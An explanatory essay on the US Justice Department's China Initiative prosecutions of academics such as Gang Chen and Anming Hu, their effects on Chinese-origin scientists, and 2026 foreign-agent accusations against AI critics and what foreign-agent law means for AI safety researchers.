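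Research integrity cases looked easier to win because prosecutors had to prove that someone had deliberately left information off a form, but not that anyone had taken a secret. According to *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021), the Justice Department argued that concealed ties reflected a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where no theft had occurred.

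The table shows how eight of the academic cases ended.

| Researcher | Institution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gang Chen | MIT | Prosecutors dropped all charges, January 2022 |
| Anming Hu | University of Tennessee | Judge acquitted him, September 2021 |
| Qing Wang | Cleveland Clinic | Prosecutors dropped the case, 2021 |
| Franklin Tao | University of Kansas | Jury convicted him in 2022; final acquittal, July 2024 |
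| Charles Lieber | Harvard | Jury convicted him of lying to investigators and tax offences, 2021 |
| Simon Ang | University of Arkansas | Pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI, 2022 |
| Song Guo Zheng | Ohio State University | Pleaded guilty to making false statements, 2020 |
| Xiao-Jiang Li | Emory University | Pleaded guilty to a tax offence, 2020 |

Prosecutors did not charge any of the eight with spying or stealing trade secrets. Tao was acquitted five years after his arrest. He had been accused of omitting information from a form that, according to Times Higher Education's *Kansas chemist gets final acquittal in China ties case* (2024), nobody had submitted to the federal government.

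### Gang Chen

Gang Chen, an MIT engineer who studies heat transfer, was making coffee at 6:30 a.m. on 14 January 2021 when ten to twenty federal agents came to his door. They handcuffed him and woke his wife and daughter.

The Department of Justice's *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud* lists two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement in a tax return. Prosecutors said Chen had hidden Chinese positions from the US Department of Energy when applying for a grant. These allegedly included advising the Chinese government as an "overseas expert" and belonging to at least two talent programmes. Courthouse News reported that Andrew Lelling, then the US Attorney in Boston, told reporters that working with foreign researchers was legal but that "it is illegal to lie about it".

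The announcement also said that Chen had received about $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the Shenzhen university's agreement was with an MIT department, not with Chen personally. MIT also paid for his defence, according to the National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed* (2022).

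A false statement on a grant application is a crime only if it is material, meaning that it could have affected the agency's decision. A year after Chen's arrest, prosecutors learned that he had not been required to disclose the affiliations in question. They could presumably have found this out before the arrest by asking the Department of Energy what its forms required. In *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* (Rollins, 2022), Lelling's successor said that new information about materiality meant her office could "no longer meet our burden of proof at trial". She also dropped the bank and tax charges.

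In the autumn of 2021, prosecutors suggested dropping the charges against Chen if he acknowledged some lawful ties to China. His lawyer considered this a very rare offer, but Chen turned it down. He feared that if he accepted, people would go on doubting his innocence or prosecutors would question him about colleagues, as he explained in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘In the end, you’re treated like a spy,’ says MIT scientist*.

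While the case lasted, MIT kept him on paid leave and barred him from the campus. Fifteen postdoctoral researchers moved to other groups, and his five or six active projects faltered. The government had supported his MIT research with nearly $19 million since 2013, but he told The Daily Northwestern (2025) that he had stopped applying for federal money, which was "not worth the risk", and had changed his field of research.

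### Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian, worked on nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. The FBI began investigating him in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and secret membership in the Thousand Talents Plan. Agents followed him for 21 months, even to the grocery store, according to The Intercept (2021). The Hill's *Federal agents admit to falsely accusing Chinese professor of being a spy*, citing the Knoxville News Sentinel, adds that they watched his son. At Hu's trial, an agent admitted he had falsely accused Hu of spying, used baseless information to get him on the no-fly list, and tried to pressure him into spying for the United States.

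Investigators found no espionage and turned to Hu's NASA grants. Congress forbids NASA to spend money on collaboration "with China or any Chinese-owned company". Hu had a part-time contract with the Beijing University of Technology, and prosecutors said he had hidden it to get NASA funding. They charged him with six counts of wire fraud and making false statements, the most serious carrying up to 20 years in prison.

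Hu had left the Beijing post off several university documents. But one Tennessee disclosure form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to report. The Beijing contract paid about $4,700 a month for an expected minimum of two months' work a year, or about $9,400. Hu had also told contacts at a NASA laboratory about his collaborations with Chinese institutions. Those contacts and Tennessee officials deleted references to the collaborations from his application, explaining that the references would conflict with NASA's rules. Some of the paperwork suggested that those rules did not cover university staff.

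The jury could not agree, and Judge Thomas Varlan then acquitted Hu on every count. He found no evidence that Hu had meant to deceive NASA. He also held that the alleged scheme could not be wire fraud, because NASA had received the research it paid for. Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021) reported that the judge saw no sign that Hu had used a Chinese university's facilities, equipment or money in that research. The Justice Department said it respected the decision but was disappointed.

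The FBI had arrested Hu in February 2020, and the University of Tennessee fired him that October. Thomas says it did so because Hu could not renew his permission to work in the United States, whereas The Intercept stresses that an agent had led the university to believe Hu had ties to the Chinese military. Both may have contributed. According to WBIR, a Knoxville television station, Hu got his post back on 1 February 2022, with $300,000 to restart his research.

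### The case for the programme, and for ending it

Defenders of the China Initiative can point out that the threat was real, as Xu's conviction showed, and that disclosure rules have a purpose. An agency that doesn't know about a researcher's second job can't tell whether the researcher is being paid twice for the same work or has promised the results to a foreign employer. Anna Puglisi, then at CSET, rejected "xenophobia or ethnic profiling" but said that the debate about it obscured the bigger question of whether the United States had a system for dealing with the problem.

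The best figures for this side come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH cleared fewer than 10% of the scientists whose foreign ties it examined. Institutions removed more than 60% of those scientists from NIH grants, and the government recovered or reached agreement on nearly $38 million in 53 cases, according to NIH. Undisclosed ties were evidently common among the scientists NIH had reason to suspect.

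But only three of these cases had led to criminal convictions. Most ended when universities or NIH took action themselves, which suggests that funders could enforce the rules without prosecutors. Their penalties can also be harsh. The journal Science reported in 2023 that 103 scientists had lost their jobs after NIH inquiries.

Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the programme on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that grouping cases by country had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. This could alienate the communities that Beijing targets. Scientists had also told him that the grant cases were putting people off research in the United States.

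Olsen believed "genuine national security concerns" had driven the prosecutions, and he did not say they had been biased. He promised to be "relentless" against the Chinese government. The main practical change was that his division would supervise research cases closely, considering intent, materiality and the connection to national security before deciding whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. Someone who voluntarily corrected an old omission would be less likely to face charges. Had prosecutors applied these tests earlier, they might never have charged Chen or Hu.

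### Fear and departures

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) provides the most cited evidence on how other scientists reacted. It surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |
| Do not feel safe as academic researchers | 72% |
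| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wish to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have had them) | 45% |
| Are afraid to do research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

Of the 445 researchers who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid the grants, and their greater fear of doing research accounted for the difference.

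The survey probably overstates the effect. The researchers could not draw a random sample, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest, and his case collapsed while the survey was under way. They had no matching survey from before 2018. Respondents were also reacting to more than prosecutors, since 83% had experienced insults outside work in the past year. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the likely bias but note that two similar surveys gave consistent results.

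The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain* summarises a published study of actual departures rather than intentions to leave. The researchers used the addresses on papers to identify 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67% over the same period, or from about 430 people a year to about 1,760.

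These figures don't isolate the effect of the China Initiative. Departures were already rising before 2018, while China was spending more on science and offering better jobs. The method relies on Chinese surnames and on where people publish, so it can count a doctoral student who always planned to go home. The pandemic also disrupted travel and hiring after 2019. The programme very likely pushed some people out, but it is uncertain how many of the extra departures it caused.

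One prominent AI researcher who left was Song-Chun Zhu of UCLA, who now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article that circulated on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him back, but that isn't evidence of why Zhu left. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers were still at American institutions in 2025, which makes a mass exodus from the field unlikely.

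*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) studied 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had been professors for seven years or less, which the study cited as evidence that tensions had driven out older colleagues. But it also found that the group had grown by around 10% a year. At that rate, about 49% would have joined within the past seven years even if nobody had left (1 − 1/1.1⁷ ≈ 0.49). The large share of newer professors is therefore weak evidence of the China Initiative's effects.

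*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* provides better evidence about research itself. After the NIH investigations began, life scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in their field, and their papers had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research. Only about half were of Chinese heritage, so the harm extended beyond the people investigators mainly targeted.

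### Whether the programme has returned

The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to re-create the programme under another name, but it did not become law. The second Trump administration is not known to have formally revived the China Initiative, but scholars told The Daily Northwestern that similar investigations have continued. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which calls the prosecutions a witch-hunt, described an investigation by Science into newer cases against Chinese researchers, in which one FBI agent reportedly played a central part. Researchers may fear prosecution whether or not a formal programme exists.

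### Too little reaction and too much

In their November 2026 essay for CSET, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argued that the United States may lose sensitive technology if it reacts too weakly to espionage, but that reacting too strongly may weaken the companies and drive away the talent it is trying to protect.

Few people would disagree with that general statement. Their point about Nvidia, that investigators should not treat different kinds of wrongdoing as one, is more useful. Hu's case illustrates the risk, because agents who suspected espionage ended up prosecuting an employment disclosure, a subject the lead agent admitted he knew little about. Emily Weinstein, another CSET analyst, had criticised the China Initiative on similar grounds. According to Axios, she wanted the department to separate research integrity from espionage and said lumping them together "does more harm than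 good".

Castro (2026) raises the same concern in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, published by ITIF. Castro writes that Nvidia had already lost Jensen Huang as chief executive, that its investors had lost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that sweeping new limits on chip exports could help Chinese competitors. Castro prefers targeted enforcement. ITIF takes the threat seriously, having called in 2025 for much stronger action against Chinese espionage, but it tends to favour the interests of American technology companies.

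Hannas and Chang also warned against dismissing an accusation just because it is politically useful to someone. Its usefulness doesn't show whether it is true or invented.

### Claims that AI's critics serve foreign interests

In 2026 American politicians and advocacy groups began to direct similar suspicions at people who oppose AI development. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) blames this opposition on Chinese and Russian state media, wealthy European donors, and a network of charities funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. The institute campaigns for more American computing infrastructure. Its report is mostly about opposition to data centres and chip export controls, and contains little about AI safety research.

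Some of the institute's evidence is solid. Chinese state outlets have openly published stories blaming American data centres for high electricity prices, and Singham has funded groups that attack export controls in terms close to Beijing's. The institute is right that people should be able to find out who pays for a political campaign. Singham has denied taking instructions from any government, and the institute itself notes that prosecutors had not charged any organisation in his network under foreign-agent law.

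The evidence about the European donors is much weaker. The institute says they have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, but that 12 opponents of data centres received about $39 million in foreign money, equal to 2% of that. This money went to organisations that also do many other things. For example, the institute cites a $1.3 million grant in 2024 to the charitable arm of a financial reform group. The group later signed a letter against data centres along with more than 230 others, but the institute does not say what the grant was for. It also does not show that the Swiss and British donors were acting for any government.

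The institute also objects to a US Senate panel on AI risk in April 2026, because two of the four speakers were Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Their positions are public and relevant to judging what they say. But Senator Bernie Sanders, who invited them, had introduced a bill to halt new data centres a month earlier, so the panel can't have given him the idea of halting them.

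Many Americans have reasons of their own to oppose data centres. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% were against building one in their area. In November, voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballots. Hannas and Chang note that OpenAI has linked Chinese influence campaigns to this issue, but say this does not prove the campaigns changed anyone's vote.

Mills (2026), in *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning*, reports that on 14 September President Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that benefited China. The following week, according to Mills, the Justice Department warned that people whose public activities, including demonstrations, further the "goals" of a foreign power must notify the government or risk prosecution. Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department in June to investigate foreign influence on opposition to AI infrastructure. Mills describes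 the warning as an extension of the Foreign Agents Registration Act and says the administration has not published evidence that foreigners are behind the opposition.

### What foreign-agent law means for AI safety researchers

FARA is mainly a disclosure law. It requires people to register if they do political work in the United States as agents of a "foreign principal", which can be a foreign government, company, foundation or individual. Deliberately failing to register is punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors charged the former Twitter employees under a separate law, which applies only to agents of foreign governments and requires them to notify the Attorney General. The reported wording about notification resembles that law at least as much as it resembles FARA.

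Both laws require a relationship with a foreign principal, such as acting on its orders or at its request, so merely holding an opinion that Beijing likes does not make someone an agent. In February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under either law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. The September warning, if Mills describes it accurately, is hard to reconcile with that policy.

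Suppose a British foundation gives a grant to an American AI safety group. If the group uses the money to test models and publishes whatever it finds, it probably does not need to register under FARA, which exempts genuine scientific and academic work. The exemption does not cover political activity. If the foundation asks the group to press Congress for a pause in AI training and approves the text of its letters, the group may have to register even though no government is involved. A group that gets most of its money from abroad should take legal advice, because parts of FARA's definition of an agent are broad. A researcher who writes a paper with a professor in Beijing and independently supports a pause does not become that professor's agent.

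The more immediate risk for most researchers is probably to their reputation. A university or donor may drop someone after an accusation that would fail in court, and a nervous researcher may turn down a useful joint project with Chinese colleagues. Funders can reduce this risk by publishing their grants and stating in the contract that they do not control the findings or any political work.

Researchers who also take federal money should list foreign posts and payments even when a form is unclear, and ask the agency in writing if they are unsure. Hu's frankness with his NASA contacts did not prevent his arrest, but the judge relied on it in acquitting him.
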